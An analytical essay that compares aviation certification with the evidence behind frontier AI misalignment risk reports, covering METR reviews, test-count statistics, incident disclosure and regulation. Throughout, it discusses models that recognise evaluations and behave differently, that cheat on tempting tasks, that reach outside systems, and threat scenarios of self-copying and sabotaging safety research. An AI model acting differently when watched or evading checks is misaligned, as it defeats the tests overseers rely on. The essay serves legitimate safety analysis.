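The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* works through the argument. Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. It then divides misalignment into types and calculates the risk from each by multiplying how likely it is, how much harm it would do and how likely safeguards are to fail to stop that harm.

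The central claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the checks Anthropic relies on. Several other claims depend on inferring that misbehaviour is rare because none has been observed, which is reasonable only if misbehaviour would usually be noticed.

The argument can therefore fail in the same way as two backups that share a fault. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned without anyone knowing, and a 10 per cent chance that safeguards would then fail. The combined probability is 0.1 per cent. Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that the model can evade the checks, in which case each of the two probabilities is 50 per cent. The combined probability rises to about 1.3 per cent, nearly all of it from the case in which the model can evade the checks.

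These figures are invented, but Anthropic recognises the problem. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. The blog post welcomes the attempt to formalise the risks but calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy".

### Comparison with the evidence for Level A software

The evidence for a frontier model resembles the evidence for Level A airliner software in some respects:

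| Evidence | Airliner software at Level A | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Detailed enough to derive tests | Broad principles and a list of catastrophic outcomes |
| Traceability | From each requirement to code and tests | From each claim to its evidence, but not to the model's weights |
| Independence | Separate checks on many of the objectives, and a regulator that can refuse approval | Outside reviewers who publish opinions |
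| Change control | Engineers analyse each change and repeat the affected checks | Developers update the previous model's risk assessment |
| Service history | Decades with similar aircraft | Months with earlier models |

Requirements are a weak point. In its constitution, a document on how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). This is a sensible requirement, but it has no equivalent of the 14° threshold in the stall-protection example, so a reviewer can't tell how many tests would be enough. Tracing requirements to the weights is no more feasible than it is for the small networks that aviation regulators are considering.

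Independence is much easier to achieve. Aviation's standard is achievable, since the industry pays many of the engineers who check software for the FAA. METR has already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, not always favourably. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

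METR had different levels of access for its two reviews of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact this review but did neither. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. In it, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

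An aircraft regulator that reached a similar conclusion could refuse approval until the manufacturer resolved the problem, whereas METR can only publish its opinion. METR's November review covered models as they stood on 15 July, almost four months earlier. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 in the meantime, and it released Mythos 5.2 less than a week after the review.

Developers can also keep better records of changes without any scientific advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes how Anthropic assessed the new model's alignment risk relative to its earlier assessment. This form of change control depends on knowing which old evidence still applies. Engineers can trace which requirements and tests a changed line of code affects, but further training can alter billions of weights at once, and nobody can trace each alteration to its effects on behaviour.

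Certification also needs document control. The summary in the system card for Mythos 5, the safety document published with the model, gave the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary, and the change log makes the correction easy to find, but the error was in one of the document's most important conclusions.

### Counting tests that a model can recognise

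If an agent passes n tests without a harmful action, its developers can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of harmful actions is below 3/n. The same rule applies to failure-free flight hours. For the email agent, which sends about 50,000 messages a year, 3,000 clean tests would give a limit of 50 harmful messages a year. To lower the limit to one a year, the developers would need 150,000 clean tests.

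Sample size is less of an obstacle for AI than for aviation. Many copies of a model can be tested at once, which is much more practical than testing an aircraft for billions of hours. Anthropic, for example, searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents in which its models had reached outside systems.

But this limit holds only if every harmful action is noticed. If a checker catches only a fraction d of them, the limit becomes 3/(nd), so a checker that misses nine in ten raises it tenfold. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, relied on an AI agent and overlooked a set that contained a fourth incident.

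The calculation also assumes that tests resemble use. Software can detect a test and behave differently during it, which a jet engine can't do. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, wrote engine software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A language model may learn to detect tests without anyone writing such a rule.

AISI found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs in one test before its release, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网. Suppose the same share applied to the 150,000 email tests, and that the model always behaved well when it thought of being tested, whatever it would do in real use. Only 6,000 tests would then be informative, and the limit would rise from one in 50,000 to one in 2,000, or 25 harmful messages a year. Even this limit would hold only if those 6,000 tests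 resembled ordinary work.

This is a worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Suspicion would also do little damage to the evidence if the model were equally suspicious in real use, since it would then behave the same way in both. The evidence becomes unreliable when a model can tell tests from real use and responds differently. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore examined models' ability to distinguish the two and their tendency to do so, using simulations where a model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company.

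Experiments have produced mixed results on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without a line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34 to 7 per cent for Fable 5.2, a version of the same model as Mythos 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for Fable 5.1. The experiment used one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

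Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and the effect reversed if the stated purpose was wrong. Tests can therefore make a model look either worse or better than it is, so developers can't correct for a model recognising a test by assuming that every result is too favourable.

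They could instead measure the effect for each model. Anthropic examines a model's internal workings to estimate how often it treats a situation as a test and lets that affect a choice. According to cheema, the estimate was 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 per cent for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema found little in the system card about how this changed the model's behaviour, which anyone applying the 3/n limit would need to know.

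### Fast releases and service history

Long experience with similar designs can partly make up for weak tests, which is how Downer explains the safety of airliners. Anthropic makes a comparable argument, based partly on its claim that the models in its August report were trained much like earlier ones, in which it had seen no severe and pervasive misalignment.

The A320 has been in service since 1988. In 2026, Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April, published a system card for Mythos 5 by June, and released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 about ten weeks apart in the autumn. Each model therefore has little time to accumulate a service record before the next replaces it.

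Heavy use compensates for some of this. Suppose people run a model for a million hours a day during its ten weeks as the newest version. If nothing goes wrong in those 70 million hours, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 4 per hundred million hours. That is still roughly 40 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition on an aircraft, but much lower than a hundred test computers could establish in ten years. The calculation assumes that people would notice any failures and that the agent's work stays about the same.

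The larger problem is whether the record applies to the next model. If peralice's tentative result is right, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 responded very differently to being told of a test, so a long record for 5.1 would have been little help in predicting how 5.2 would respond. The training methods may have been similar, but the models still differed in a way that affects how their tests should be interpreted.

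### The case for building a record through use

Supporters of gradual deployment can reply that aviation did not begin with a good record either. Airlines flew for decades before DO-178 existed, and the industry learned from accidents. AI developers could likewise release a model to a few users with narrow permissions, add users and permissions as evidence accumulates, report incidents and let outsiders investigate them.

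AISI has already done some of this. It published an account of its own incident, stopped its riskiest tests and changed their safeguards before resuming most of its work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the most serious ones, including how training produced the behaviour. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct these investigations or at least review them.

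Independent evaluators are also getting more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its findings. Anthropic argues that evaluators need this access because a company can't publish details that would help attackers or are commercially sensitive. It also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company.

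These measures would reproduce much of what makes accident investigation useful in aviation, but they are weaker, mainly because companies still decide what to disclose and on what terms. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for restricting the investigators' access. The reader wanted investigators to be as independent as the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pressed Anthropic on which incidents it had disclosed and whether the three it had then reported were the only ones. The question was reasonable, since a fourth incident later became known.

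Gradual deployment also works best if danger grows gradually. An operator who gives an agent slightly more authority each month can stop after a minor failure. But Anthropic notes in its report's limitations that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow. If they do, good results with a small model or narrow permissions could be a poor guide to the next step.

### Legal and voluntary requirements in December 2026

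The EU's AI Act has the strongest binding rules on general-purpose models as such. Developers must document their models. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice offers one way to show compliance, much as DO-178C does for aircraft software. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by examining models, ordering developers to restrict or withdraw them, and imposing fines.

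Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments under the White House accord of September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they accepted in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

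| | Aircraft certification | EU AI Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approval required before use | Yes | No | No |
| Outside examiner | Regulator and its approved engineers | Commission, if it chooses to examine a model | Auditor hired by the company |
| Tolerable failure rate | Set for each grade of severity | None | None in the published commitments |

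The AI Act falls short of certification mainly because the developer is the first to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. The Commission can intervene, but a model can reach the public before any outsider has agreed with that judgement. The Act also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, whereas aviation software is graded by the harm its failure could do in a particular aircraft. The same model could draft birthday messages or run a company's payments, and its failures would have very different consequences in each use. The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, but the developer's duties for the model don't increase with the authority that a customer gives it.

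The accord is weaker because it is voluntary and each company will have its own internal standards. An auditor could find that a company follows its standards perfectly even if those standards omit an important danger. A stall-protection program can likewise pass every test against a faulty requirement. The companies are also due to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.
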